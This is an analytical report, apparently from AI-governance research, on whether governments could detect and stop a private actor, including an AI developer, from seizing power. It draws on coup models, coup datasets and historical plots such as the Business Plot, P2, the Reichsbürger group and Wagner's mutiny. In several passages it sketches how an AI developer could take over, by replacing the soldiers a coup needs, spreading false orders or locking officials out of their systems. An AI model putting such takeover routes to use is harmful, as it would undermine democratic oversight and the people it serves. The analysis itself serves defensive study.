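In *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*, Besley and Robinson (2010) studied how governments choose the size of an army when they know that a strong one may stage a coup. According to the summary in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015), if a society is divided enough over public spending, its rulers cannot credibly promise soldiers the pay that would keep an army of the ideal size loyal, so they settle for a smaller one. McMahon and Slantchev object that rulers who always do this never suffer a coup, so the theory cannot explain why coups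 happen.

Their own model has three steps:

1. A ruler picks a general and decides what resources to give him.
2. The general stays loyal or attempts a coup.
3. A threat from outside the government arrives, and whoever is in charge has to fight it. The threat may be foreign or domestic.

Call the strength of the force S, which combines its resources with the general's competence, and the size of the threat T. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1), because the ruler's personal defences have a strength of 1. The general's force then defeats the threat with probability S/(S + T). If he wins as a loyal servant he gets b, his share of the good things in the existing order, and if he wins as the new ruler he gets 1. Attempting a coup costs him c whatever happens. He therefore stays loyal when

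b × S/(S + T) ≥ S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c.

A larger threat makes a general's rewards less likely to last, whether he stays loyal or takes power, because he faces the same threat either way. The losses from staging a coup stay the same, so if the threat is large enough, the extra reward of ruling no longer outweighs them.

In their charts, McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.30, and compare a small threat of 1 with a large threat of 4. They also make the general sixteen times as competent as the ruler, in which case the best force for meeting the large threat has a strength of 4. With that force the general expects:

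| Threat | If he stays loyal | If he attempts a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Small (T = 1) | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.30 = 0.34 |
| Large (T = 4) | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.10 |

He stays loyal against the large threat and rebels if the threat is small.

No coup occurs when the ruler knows how large the threat is. She can give the general a force of 4 against the large threat. Against the small one, she limits the force to about 2.2, the most he can have without rebelling. A force of 3 would be better for fighting, so preventing a coup lowers the chance of defeating the small threat from 75 to 69 per cent.

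The dilemma returns when only the general knows the size of the threat. If the ruler builds a force of 2.2, she will never face a coup, but she has only a 35 per cent chance of defeating a large threat, compared with 50 per cent for the better force. If she builds a force close to 4 and the threat turns out to be small, the general will attempt a coup.

Governments are poorly placed to judge how dangerous an AI developer is, and the agency that knows most would have a reason to exaggerate the danger if reporting a small one meant a smaller budget. The model may understate the risk of a coup when the threat is an AI developer, because in it the general must still fight the enemy after taking power. If he could seize the developer's systems and use them himself, a more powerful developer would make a coup more attractive.

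Security officials might stand aside for a private usurper if they expected to keep their jobs under him. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can betray a dictator in the same way, by declining to resist an uprising or rebellion, and that competent armies often survive the change of regime.

Rulers can also protect themselves through coup-proofing, which means taking measures, such as creating rival forces, that make it harder for their own soldiers to overthrow them. Another option is to share power. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that governments founded by rebels last so long partly because their leaders can make credible deals with commanders who fought beside them. But a government that fears its own forces will often divide or weaken them, so a private plotter is likely to meet the weakest response in the countries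 with the most reason to fear a coup.

### Restraint by design

A defender of the existing arrangements could reply that the agencies are doing what a democracy wants of them. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security*, from the US Air Force's Air University, treats civilian control and military effectiveness as things to balance. A country that wants a lot of control will have to accept some loss of effectiveness, which may include a slow response to a powerful company.

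This argument also fits the threshold formula. The earlier example put the harm to society from wrongly seizing a developer at 10 units, counting only lost research and investment. Citizens who fear the precedent for newspapers and opposition parties might put the total harm at 90, equal to the harm from a miss. That would raise society's own threshold to 50 per cent and make the agency's 53 per cent look about right. Much of the disagreement over whether agencies are too timid with companies is about the size of this harm, which nobody knows how to measure.

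Democratic restraint can look like a ruler's fear of his generals because both leave the forces weak at home, but democratic limits also forbid the ruler to use the agencies against his critics. If restraint is deliberate, it should apply to the weak and the powerful alike, and another institution should be ready to do what the agencies may not. American agencies have spied on weak domestic groups, and the law allows them to study companies. Both facts count against deliberate restraint as the explanation. A defender could answer that the spying broke the rules and that people with so much power are right to be more cautious than the law requires.

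Several of these explanations could be true of the same case, so the most useful histories record what officials knew, how they interpreted it and what they feared.

| Explanation | Prediction | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimates of intent | Officials know how powerful the actor is but assume goodwill on little evidence | Officials judged the actor hostile and still did nothing |
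| Costly false alarms | Agencies are timid with actors who can hit back and bold with those who cannot | Agencies avoided even cheap and quiet enquiries |
| Routine | Agencies overlook actors for whom no office is responsible, until a foreign link appears | Agencies with staff and money for watching domestic companies missed them just as often |
| Dependence and capture | The agency that most needs the company defends it | Agencies that needed nothing from the company were just as lenient |
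| Guardianship dilemma | Governments that fear a coup keep their forces too weak or divided to stop a private usurper | Governments with nothing to fear from their forces responded just as feebly |
| Democratic design | Agencies hold back from weak and powerful alike, and another institution acts | Agencies pursued weak groups and left powerful actors alone, or no other institution could act |

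## What coup statistics include and leave out

Political scientists have compiled long lists of coups since the Second World War. These lists cannot show how often private actors seize power, mainly because they focus on attempts by people who already belonged to the state. They are more useful for studying how governments have stopped coups and why plotters have needed so much help from soldiers.

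### Three lists of coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They have kept updating their list, and most scholars use their definition of a coup, according to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*. The *Coup d'État Project*, from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, is a longer list that includes plots that never became attempts. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, introduced a third list, Colpus, to provide better information on who the plotters were and what they were trying to achieve.

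| List | Period | Latest count | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950 onwards | 491 attempts by May 2024 | About half succeeded |
| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | 1,161 events | 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts, 281 conspiracies |
| Colpus, by Chin and colleagues | 1946 onwards | More than 582 attempts by 2022 | Separates coups against a whole regime from those against only its leader |

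The figure of 491 comes from *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, and the Colpus figure comes from its researchers' *Historical Dictionary of Modern Coups d'État* (2022). All these totals are provisional. Powell and Thyne have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, and they expect to make substantial revisions soon. The Cline Center's total was 1,000 in early 2024. It has since added 161 events, 113 of which its staff found by reviewing Colpus and the cases that Powell and Thyne had rejected.

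The success rate also depends on what the compilers count as a failure. In the Cline Center's data, 472 of 880 actual attempts succeeded, or 54 per cent. If the 281 conspiracies count as failures too, the rate drops to 41 per cent.

Soldiers lead most coups. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) identifies the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. High-ranking officers were the largest group, and civilians led only a small number. Even a civilian coup leader may hold government office rather than be a private person. Mamadou Dia, who led a failed attempt in Senegal in 1962, was the country's prime minister.

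### Why an attempt by a company would not count

Powell and Thyne define a coup as an open and unlawful attempt to remove a country's leader, made by soldiers or other powerful people who already belong to the state. A company acting alone could not carry out a coup under this definition, even if it drove the president out of the capital.

Powell and Thyne had good reason for the restriction, because earlier researchers with wider definitions had mixed coups up with civil wars and revolutions, which have different causes. They merged 14 older lists into 2,141 possible coups and rejected 809 after checking. The rejects included 153 cases of rebel fighting, 43 popular protests and 18 efforts by foreign governments or mercenaries. Another 167 involved no open move to take power, and most of these were plots or rumours. Powell and Thyne leave plots out partly because governments often invent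 or exaggerate them to justify repression.

A private strategic threat could also fail to meet other parts of the definition. An oligarch who dictates policy to a president leaves the president in office. A company that paralyses a ministry by withdrawing its service may break no law. German police arrested Prince Reuss and his associates before they had openly tried to overthrow the government, so their plot would not count regardless of who had taken part.

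The lists may still include privately backed coups that nobody has labelled as such. Powell and Thyne include the 1953 coup in Iran, despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians carried it out. By the same reasoning, if a company paid a general to overthrow the government, they would count the coup but record nothing about the company. The Cline Center records whether foreign governments were involved in a coup, but has no such entry for businesses.

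The Cline Center's own definition is broader, covering attempts to overthrow any branch of a national government, and its "dissident" category can include civilians. Cline Center researchers classed the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol as both a dissident coup and an auto-coup, an attempt by a sitting leader to take or keep power illegally. They might well class an AI developer's attempt as a dissident coup. But they do not list companies separately from other dissidents, so anyone looking for past attempts by companies would have to read 365 pages of source notes.

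Researchers who advise governments often count only coups by insiders, as Powell and Thyne do. The Center for Systemic Peace compiled its coup list for a research task force that the CIA funded, and the list includes only plots by factions within the ruling or political elites. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for American officials, covers challenges from within the state apparatus, and only in other countries. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Russian mercenary company Wagner, sent an armed column towards Moscow. A month later GZERO Media's *The Graphic Truth* called the coup in Niger the first known coup of that year and excluded Prigozhin's mutiny in a parenthesis.

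### Why no count means no base rate

Estimates of how likely an event is often start from its base rate, which is how often it has happened in the past. For ordinary coups, *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* divides 491 attempts by more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) and gets a base rate of about 4 per cent a year.

Suppose researchers had searched all 12,000 country-years for private seizures of power and found none. If the true chance in each country-year were r, the probability of finding none would be

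(1 − r)<sup>12,000</sup>.

The chance of an empty record falls below 5 per cent once r exceeds about 3/12,000, or 0.025 per cent. An empty record would therefore be good evidence that the rate was lower, at least if all countries and years were alike. With about 195 countries, a rate of 0.025 per cent would still mean one private seizure of power somewhere about every twenty years.

But nobody has done that search. The compilers excluded such events by definition or did not label them, so their absence from the tables does not support even the 0.025 per cent limit. Nor does it suggest that private seizures are common and overlooked. Most companies covered by a proper search would have had no army and no technology that could replace one, so the results might be weak evidence about an AI developer with far greater capabilities.

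### How rulers have protected themselves

The evidence on coup-proofing is better. In a 1999 article, James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria had stayed in power. They gave the most sensitive commands to relatives and members of trusted communities, built armed forces parallel to the regular army, and had several security agencies watch the soldiers and one another. All three governments had already survived for a long time, so these case studies cannot show how often the same measures failed elsewhere, and the article reports no effect size.

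Erica De Bruin tested one of these measures, counterbalancing, on a much larger sample. Counterbalancing means setting other armed forces, such as a presidential guard or militarised police, against the regular army. She collected data on the security forces of 110 countries between 1960 and 2010 and used statistical models to separate the effect of counterbalancing from other causes of coups. In a 2018 article and the book *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), she found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had such forces. However, creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year, apparently because army officers resented the rival and wanted to act before it grew strong.

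A ruler would have to weigh the two effects. If he faces a 4 per cent chance of an attempt each year, and half of attempts succeed, his yearly risk of losing power to a coup is 2 per cent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new guard cuts the success rate to 30 per cent but doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. His risk that year rises to 2.4 per cent (30 per cent of 8 per cent). If attempts then return to their old frequency, his risk in the second year falls to 1.2 per cent. His total risk over the two years is about 3.6 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent without the guard.

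Rulers tend to create such forces when they already fear a coup, so the existing danger may explain some of the rise in attempts. But the new force itself caused resentment in Ghana, where Kwame Nkrumah built up a guard regiment outside the army's control. The officers who overthrew him in 1966 listed it among their grievances.

A presidential guard may foil coups partly by preventing plotters from capturing the leader. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups between 1950 and 2017, found that coups were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the leader. Its results also suggest that capture is less likely if the leader already has a presidential guard to counterbalance the army.

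Niger's presidential guard has overthrown one ruler and protected his successor, much as the guardianship dilemma would lead one to expect. In July 2023 members of the guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and their commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, replaced him. In August 2026 rebel soldiers tried to seize the presidential palace and national television, then retreated to an air base beside the capital's airport, according to allAfrica's *Des dizaines d'arrestations parmi les soldats mutinés, retour au calme à Niamey* (2026). The presidential guard stayed loyal to Tchiani and retook the base, according to allAfrica's *Niger* (2026).

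### Why plotters need other soldiers to go along

The force that overthrows a government is often tiny compared with the army that could have stopped it. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh tries to explain this using about 300 hours of interviews with people involved in coups in Ghana and a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. He argues that the outcome of a coup depends mostly on what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Few want to fight their comrades or end up on the losing side, so they try to work out who will win and then support that side.

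Suppose there are two battalions, each with a commander who prefers the present government. These payoffs are invented:

| | The other battalion stays loyal | The other battalion joins the coup |
|---|---|---|
| This battalion stays loyal | 2 | −10 |
| This battalion joins the coup | −10 | 1 |

The losses of 10 stand for soldiers of the same army killing each other. If a commander thinks the other battalion will join with probability q, he expects 2(1 − q) − 10q from staying loyal and q − 10(1 − q) from joining. Joining is better for him when

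q − 10(1 − q) > 2(1 − q) − 10q,

which simplifies to 23q > 12, or q above about 52 per cent. He likes the government twice as much as the plotters, yet he will join them once he thinks the other commander is slightly more likely than not to do so.

This is why plotters so often head for the radio or television station. They want to announce that the coup has already succeeded, because if enough officers believe them, it will succeed. Singh calls this "making a fact". Governments can use the same method. After the fighting in Niger in 2026, state television showed mutineers surrendering to the presidential guard with their hands up, so that any undecided unit could see the attempt had failed.

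Rival accounts treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as something like an election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer. Singh's account better explains cases in which a small band took over a country whose army did not particularly want it in power, as Jerry Rawlings's men did in Ghana at the end of 1981. It may work less well where a ruler has set up a separate guard to counterbalance the army, because guards who would lose everything under a new ruler have a reason to fight even when they expect to lose.

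Plotters therefore need many people to go along with a coup, even if only a few start it. They have to recruit some of these people beforehand, and any of them might refuse or inform the authorities. Everyone else has to stand aside on the day. A general can manage this more easily than a businessman, because soldiers are used to obeying him and expect their comrades to obey him too. Singh's argument gives a reason to think that purely private coups really have been rare, regardless of what the compilers chose to count. It would be much weaker if AI systems could do the work of most of these people, as some researchers expect.

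### What a democracy can learn about a company

The average of 4 per cent a year for ordinary coups combines countries that have had many coups with countries that have had none. Only 12 of the 457 attempts that Powell and Thyne counted up to 2010 took place in Europe, and four of those succeeded. The starting estimate for a military coup in a stable democracy should therefore be well below 4 per cent, and there is no measured rate for a private one.

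The success rate of about half does not apply to companies either. As *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out, plotters hold back unless they have some assurance of winning, so the lists mostly contain attempts that looked promising to the plotters. A company might judge its chances less accurately than a general would, or it might wait until its lead was so large that it could hardly fail.

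The findings on prevention concern governments that feared their own soldiers. A presidential guard can stop soldiers from capturing a president, but it is little use against a company that locks officials out of their computers. The closest equivalent to counterbalancing would be to support a rival supplier, so that the state could do without the first. If companies behave like the officers in De Bruin's data, the first supplier would be most tempted to use its power just after the government announced the plan. Nobody has tested this analogy on companies.

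Singh's account is easier to apply because it concerns how people react to an attempt rather than who makes it. Officials can work out whose cooperation a company would need to override the government, and whether those people could tell a genuine order from a false one. That ability is especially important when the company runs the networks that carry orders, since it could spread a false announcement and block the reply.

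Lists of coups are least useful for learning where a government's response breaks down. Powell and Thyne record 230 failed attempts up to 2010, but not whether an intelligence service had noticed the plotters, whether anyone took its warning seriously, or whether the plotters were simply incompetent. Two attempts could be recorded the same way even if one failed because the security service was excellent and the other because the service was very lucky.

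## Coup plots and mutinies led or financed by private individuals

Four cases are documented well enough to trace the authorities' response from the first warning to the outcome: an alleged scheme by American financiers in the 1930s, the Italian Masonic lodge P2, a group that German police arrested in 2022, and the Russian mercenary company Wagner's 2023 mutiny. In each, someone who held no state office led or financed the effort.

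### The Business Plot

Smedley Butler, a retired Marine Corps general who had won the Medal of Honor twice, was a hero to many veterans of the First World War. In July 1933 the bond salesman Gerald MacGuire began to visit him. MacGuire wanted him to speak for the gold standard at the convention of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation. Butler said that MacGuire once threw $18,000 in thousand-dollar bills onto a hotel bed. Robert Sterling Clark, an heir to the Singer sewing-machine fortune, then visited Butler and said he would spend half of his $30 million to save the other half.

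In August 1934 MacGuire returned from a tour of Europe that Clark had paid for, bringing a much bigger proposal. Butler described it to a congressional committee, whose statement appears in Wikisource's *McCormack-Dickstein Committee*. Under the proposal, Butler would lead an organisation of 500,000 veterans, like one MacGuire had seen in France. A new "secretary of general affairs" would take over President Roosevelt's heavier duties and leave him as a figurehead. MacGuire said he had $3 million to start with and could get $300 million.

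Butler asked Paul Comly French, a journalist he trusted, to hear MacGuire for himself. French later swore that MacGuire had told him the country needed a fascist government. Butler, the man the plotters most wanted to recruit, was the first person to notice the plot, and the authorities might have learned nothing if he had kept quiet.

In the autumn Butler took the story to J. Edgar Hoover, head of the agency soon to be called the FBI. According to Stone's *The Business Plot* (2021), Hoover could not investigate the charges himself. Ten years earlier, after a series of abuses, the attorney general had restricted Hoover's agents to investigating violations of federal law, according to the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of the 1970s (*Establishing a Permanent Domestic Intelligence Structure*). In May 1934 Roosevelt had asked his officials whether to investigate American Nazi groups. They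 wanted to, but asked "under what law?" and settled on immigration law (FBI, 2004). Agents therefore looked only for foreigners working with these groups, whereas MacGuire's known backers were American.

Seditious conspiracy was already a federal crime, so the law was less of an obstacle than this suggests. Hoover seems to have read the law narrowly. Another veteran, Peter Green, wrote to Congress that two men had asked him to lead the western wing of a fascist veterans' association. According to MuckRock's *The General, the FBI, and the fascist plot to overthrow democracy*, Hoover replied that the letter disclosed no federal crime and that he saw no need to act. His reply concerned Green's letter, so it is only indirect evidence of what he thought of Butler's story.

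That left Congress, where a House committee on Nazi and other propaganda, led by John McCormack and Samuel Dickstein, heard Butler on 20 November 1934. MacGuire denied almost everything, and bank records then contradicted him. He had sworn he was in Chicago in late September 1933, but a New York bank had sold him letters of credit on two days in that period, and he had paid for some of them with thirteen $1,000 bills. The committee found about $75,000 that he could not explain. It may have counted some of this money twice, because the total included deposits to an account from which he drew $20,000 on the day he spent the thirteen bills.

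The committee refused to call the most prominent men whom witnesses had named, saying it had only hearsay about them. It wanted to question Clark, who was in Europe, and his lawyer, Albert Christmas. JTA's *Charge Coup Fund to Wall St. Broker* reported that the next hearing would be on 17 December. According to Galka's *The Business Plot in the American Press* (2017), Christmas testified on 29 December, five days before the committee's powers ran out. He admitted writing the gold-standard speech that MacGuire had denied giving to Butler. The House refused to extend the inquiry, and Clark never testified.

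In February 1935 the committee reported that it had verified all of Butler's pertinent statements except the direct proposal to create the veterans' organisation, for which it relied on MacGuire's letters to Clark from Europe. In the published extracts, MacGuire praises the French league at length but does not mention founding one in America. The evidence that he lied about rich men's money is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a coup. Even so, the committee wrote that the attempts "were discussed, were planned" and might have gone ahead when the backers thought it expedient. It found no link to any fascist movement in Europe.

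Nobody faced charges, even for perjury, and MacGuire died that March. Roger Baldwin of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that federal conspiracy law plainly applied. A prosecutor would still have had trouble proving that the plotters intended to use force, because in Butler's own account MacGuire insisted that the veterans would support the president rather than frighten him.

Historians disagree about how serious the plot was. Arthur Schlesinger thought that MacGuire had some wild scheme in mind but that the republic was hardly in danger. Robert Burk saw a mixture of influence-peddling by a few financiers and self-serving accusations by Butler. Hans Schmidt, Butler's biographer, believed Butler but could not work out whether MacGuire was acting for others or for himself. Stone calls the plot a genuine attempt at dictatorship. If Schlesinger was right, the government lost nothing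 by dropping the matter, but it did not know that at the time, and questioning Clark when he came home would have taken very little effort.

Hoover's agents did take an interest in Butler. The Church Committee found an August 1936 memorandum in which Hoover referred to earlier intelligence on right-wing figures in America, including Butler. That same month, Roosevelt asked Hoover for a broad picture of fascism and communism in the country. The resulting programme came to cover law-abiding groups and individuals, so within two years an agency that had been too restricted to examine a possible coup was producing false alarms.

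### The P2 lodge

Licio Gelli, a Tuscan businessman, built his network inside Italian Freemasonry. The Grand Master of the country's largest Masonic body could initiate members privately, so that only he knew who they were, and placed them in a secret lodge called Propaganda. Gelli took over this lodge and rented its offices in the name of a centre for contemporary history (Anselmi, 1984, *Relazione della Commissione parlamentare d'inchiesta sulla loggia massonica P2*).

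Gelli was especially interested in the secret services. When Vito Miceli, a general in army intelligence, hoped to become head of the SID, the main military intelligence service, Gelli recommended him to the defence minister's secretary. Miceli got the job and then joined Gelli's lodge, according to l'Unità (1990), the Communist Party's newspaper, which was hostile to Gelli. Other officers said at disciplinary hearings that their superiors had hinted they would have to join to be promoted, according to extracts from the parliamentary inquiry in l'Unità (1984). They had an obvious motive for saying so, but the claim is plausible given who else belonged.

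In the mid-1970s, long before the scandal, a police anti-terrorism office under Emilio Santillo wrote reports on Gelli and his lodge, but nothing came of them. The breakthrough came by accident, when two Milan magistrates, Giuliano Turone and Gherardo Colombo, were investigating the banker Michele Sindona in a financial case and found that he had dealings with Gelli. On 17 March 1981 they sent finance police to search Gelli's premises. In his office at a clothing factory in Castiglion Fibocchi, the officers found a list of 962 names.

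The list included Giuseppe Santovito, who ran military intelligence, Giulio Grassini, who ran domestic intelligence, and Walter Pelosi, who coordinated the two. It also included Orazio Giannini, the commander of the finance police. Giannini telephoned the colonel leading the search, while it was under way, and warned him about the names he would find. The colonel carried on and delivered the papers to Milan.

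The magistrates took the list to the prime minister, Arnaldo Forlani, about a week later. He published it after two months, and his government resigned within days. The service chiefs lost their posts, and in January 1982 parliament dissolved the lodge by law.

Some of the men on the list said it was false. The domestic intelligence service studied it and ruled out forgery, according to l'Unità. This is fairly strong evidence that the list was genuine, because the service's own former head was on it and the service would have gained from finding it forged. The parliamentary inquiry led by Tina Anselmi held 147 sittings and heard 198 people over more than thirty months. A majority of its members accepted the list as broadly reliable and concluded that Gelli had long been connected with the secret services, which would explain why they had produced so little about him. Attilio Bastianini, a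 Liberal senator, voted against the majority's text and complained of too many diversions, but his *Relazione di minoranza* (Bastianini, 1984) likewise described P2 after 1976 as a system of control.

It is less clear that P2 was planning a coup. Giuseppe De Lutiis, a historian of the Italian secret services, argued in a draft for a later inquiry by the Italian Parliament that anti-communist plotters had given up preparing for a coup and were using P2 members to steer institutions from the inside. In 1994 a Rome court acquitted leading P2 members of conspiring against the state. But a state whose intelligence chiefs all belong to one businessman's secret society has a serious problem even if he never plans a coup. P2 had captured the intelligence services, and its hold was broken by magistrates who were independent of them and found the membership list while investigating something else.

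### The Reichsbürger plot

German agencies were already watching the kind of people who joined Heinrich XIII Prinz Reuss. The Reichsbürger, or "citizens of the Reich", are a loose movement that denies that the Federal Republic is a legitimate state. In October 2016 one of them shot a police officer dead in Bavaria. A month later the domestic intelligence service, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, began to monitor the movement nationwide. In 2022 it estimated that the movement had about 23,000 adherents.

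Prosecutors say Reuss and others formed their group in 2021. An armed unit was to storm the parliament in Berlin and arrest politicians, a council under Reuss was to take over the government, and more than 280 local militia companies were to deal with any resistance. The members were waiting for a signal from a secret alliance of foreign governments, which does not exist. Reuss also approached Russian officials, but prosecutors have no evidence that they helped him.

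Thomas Haldenwang, the service's president at the time, said it had known about the group since the spring of 2022. Investigators listened to telephone calls and followed members for months to find out who belonged and what weapons they had. The authorities had the legal power they needed, because the service's mandate covered the group and German prosecutors can charge people with forming a terrorist group before it has attacked anyone.

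On 7 December 2022, roughly eight months after the service became aware of the group, about 3,000 officers searched more than 130 properties and arrested 25 people, including one in Austria and one in Italy. Prosecutors later said the group had access to about 380 firearms and 148,000 rounds of ammunition. Journalists had heard about the raids in advance and were waiting at some of the addresses.

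A year later federal prosecutors charged 27 people, most of them with membership of a terrorist organisation and preparing high treason. One died before trial. The trials of the other 26 opened in Stuttgart, Frankfurt and Munich between April and June 2024. The Frankfurt court heard the case against Reuss and the other alleged leaders, and the Stuttgart court heard the case against the alleged military wing. By the summer of 2025 no court had reached a verdict. Defence lawyers have presented the plan as a fantasy that nobody could have carried out.

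Reuss's group was probably never a strategic threat, whatever its members intended. A few dozen people might have killed members of parliament, but it is hard to see how they could have governed Germany, and the foreign armies they were counting on were imaginary. The agencies competently handled a dangerous terrorist plot, which is the kind of work they were set up to do.

### The Wagner mutiny

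The Russian state largely created Wagner, the private army that marched on Moscow. Its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had grown rich on state catering contracts. Wagner fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and Africa, although Russian law did not provide for private armies. The defence ministry gave it ammunition and heavy weapons, and in 2022 the authorities let Prigozhin recruit fighters in prisons. After the mutiny, President Putin said the state had financed Wagner entirely, paying about 86 billion roubles ($1 billion) in the year to May 2023.

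Prigozhin had made his anger public for months, publishing videos that insulted the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the head of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. In late May 2023 Wagner finished capturing the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut and began to withdraw. On 10 June Shoigu ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with his ministry by 1 July. Putin backed the order, which would have ended Wagner's independence.

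It is less certain what the agencies knew about the mutiny itself. The Washington Post reported that American agencies picked up signs of an armed move in mid-June, and the New York Times reported that they briefed senior officials on 21 June, two days before it began. The Wall Street Journal reported that Prigozhin had planned to seize Shoigu and Gerasimov during a visit to southern Russia, but started early because the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had found out. Viktor Zolotov, who commands the National Guard, also said there had been leaks from Prigozhin's camp. The newspapers relied mostly on unnamed officials, and Zolotov had good reason to claim that he had seen the mutiny coming. If these accounts are right, Russian agencies had noticed the danger and Putin had two or three days to act.

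On the evening of 23 June 2023, Yevgeny Prigozhin accused Russia's defence ministry of shelling his Wagner camps and announced a "march for justice". By morning his men held the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, where two senior generals talked with him in the courtyard. A column drove north and, by his account, came within 200 kilometres of Moscow.

Wagner's column met little resistance on the ground. Russia's best troops were in Ukraine, and the National Guard units along the road had no tanks. Some of the armed forces did fight, and Wagner shot down several military aircraft and killed their crews, but most soldiers and police let the column pass. This fits well with Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers try to work out which side will win and then join it. Prigozhin said he was marching against the ministers and not the president, which gave doubtful officers a good excuse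 to wait. Once Putin called the mutiny treason on television on the morning of 24 June, no senior commander publicly joined it, and Prigozhin could no longer pretend that the president might be on his side.

That evening President Lukashenko of Belarus announced a deal. The column turned back, the FSB dropped its criminal case, and Prigozhin was to move to Belarus. He died two months later when his plane crashed north-west of Moscow. American officials suspected an explosion on board, and the Kremlin denied any involvement.

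### How the theories fare

| Case | Who noticed first | Time taken to judge | Who had authority | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Plot | Butler, whom the plotters tried to recruit | Three months from his testimony to the committee's report | Justice Department; Congress could only inquire | Filed no charges |
| P2 | A police office in the 1970s, then Milan magistrates by accident | Years of unused warnings, then two months | Magistrates, the government and parliament | Replaced the service chiefs and dissolved the lodge |
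| Reichsbürger | Domestic intelligence service | About eight months | Federal prosecutors and police | Arrested the group before it attacked |
| Wagner | Reportedly American and Russian intelligence | Days, without a decision | Putin | Made a bargain after a day's march |

The routine explanation, that agencies overlook actors for whom no office is responsible, fits the American and German cases best. Hoover's agents were assigned to investigate German links, but had no assignment that covered rich Americans. The German service had been monitoring the Reichsbürger for more than five years when it noticed Reuss's group. A foreign connection made no difference in that case, because the service was already responsible for monitoring domestic enemies of the constitution.

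P2 is the clearest example of capture. The Russian defence ministry merely depended on Wagner. As one would expect of a dependent customer, it became much tougher three weeks after Bakhmut fell, when it needed Prigozhin less. He mutinied between the announcement of the new contracts and the deadline for signing them. This timing fits one inference from Erica De Bruin's findings, which is that a supplier facing replacement may strike early. A government planning to replace an AI developer that its armed forces rely on would have reason to secure an alternative before announcing the change.

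The guardianship dilemma also explains part of the Russian response. Putin had divided his forces among the army, the National Guard and Wagner, so none was well placed to stop another. After Wagner's mutiny, Viktor Zolotov, the head of the National Guard, asked for tanks for his troops, and Putin agreed.

Fear of a damaging false alarm only partly explains the American case. It could explain why a congressman would hesitate to summon a partner of J.P. Morgan on hearsay, but not why nobody questioned Clark, whose money the committee had traced. The idea that agencies underestimate hostile intent is least convincing in Russia, where Prigozhin's hatred of the military leadership was public and the security services are said to have warned Putin. Deliberate democratic restraint explains the Italian case better than the American one. In both countries an institution outside the security agencies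 took up the case, but the Italian magistrates had the power to search and seize, while the American committee ran out of time.

### Are agencies better at catching outsiders?

The only group that agencies stopped early, Reuss's, was also the most marginal and openly rejected the state. Reuss's relatives had called him a confused old man months before his arrest. The suspects were hardly outcasts, since they included a serving judge who had sat in parliament and several former army officers, but none of them had a friend in the cabinet or supplied anything the government needed. Clark, Gelli and Prigozhin were far better placed, which could suggest, but doesn't establish, that agencies are more likely to stop outsiders than insiders.

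Four cases are too few to show that a group's social standing affects whether it is caught early. If standing made no difference and exactly one of the four groups was going to be caught early, there would be a one in four chance that it was the only marginal group, so the pattern could easily be luck. The countries also differed in their laws, their decades and the kind of plot they faced, and any of these differences could explain why Germany caught its plotters early. Open hostility is not enough to get a plotter stopped either, since Prigozhin was openly hostile to the defence ministry and was not stopped before his mutiny.

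The pattern may also look stronger than it is, because the press will report the arrest of 25 people by 3,000 officers but won't hear about a private warning to a well-connected financier.

A better test would be to look for outsiders whom agencies missed, as happened in Germany. The National Socialist Underground, a neo-Nazi cell, murdered ten people between 2000 and 2007, most of them from immigrant families. Its members were known extremists before they went into hiding, and the domestic intelligence services had paid informants in the circles around them. The police identified the cell only in November 2011, after two of its members robbed a bank and killed themselves.

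## Companies that held powers of a state or that a state depended on

A powerful company can be harder for a government to confront than a coup plotter, because the government's defence and intelligence agencies may need what the company sells. The East India Company, Standard Oil, AT&T, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and SpaceX all supplied something that defence or intelligence officials wanted, and those officials usually protected the companies. Legislatures, courts and competition authorities tried to restrain them, with mixed results.

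### The East India Company

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia, and for well over a century its soldiers were little more than warehouse guards. Its three regional armies began to grow in the 1740s, when Britain's rivalry with France spread to India, according to the National Army Museum. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 Company troops defeated an army of nearly 40,000. The following year the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and the revenue paid for more soldiers.

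The East India Company's armies had about 200,000 men by 1824, according to NIOS, India's open-schooling institute. Cartwright, in *The Armies of the East India Company*, puts the eventual total at more than 250,000. The historian William Dalrymple says the Company's force was twice the size of the British army in 1803, though the ratio varied widely because Britain's army grew and shrank with the wars against France.

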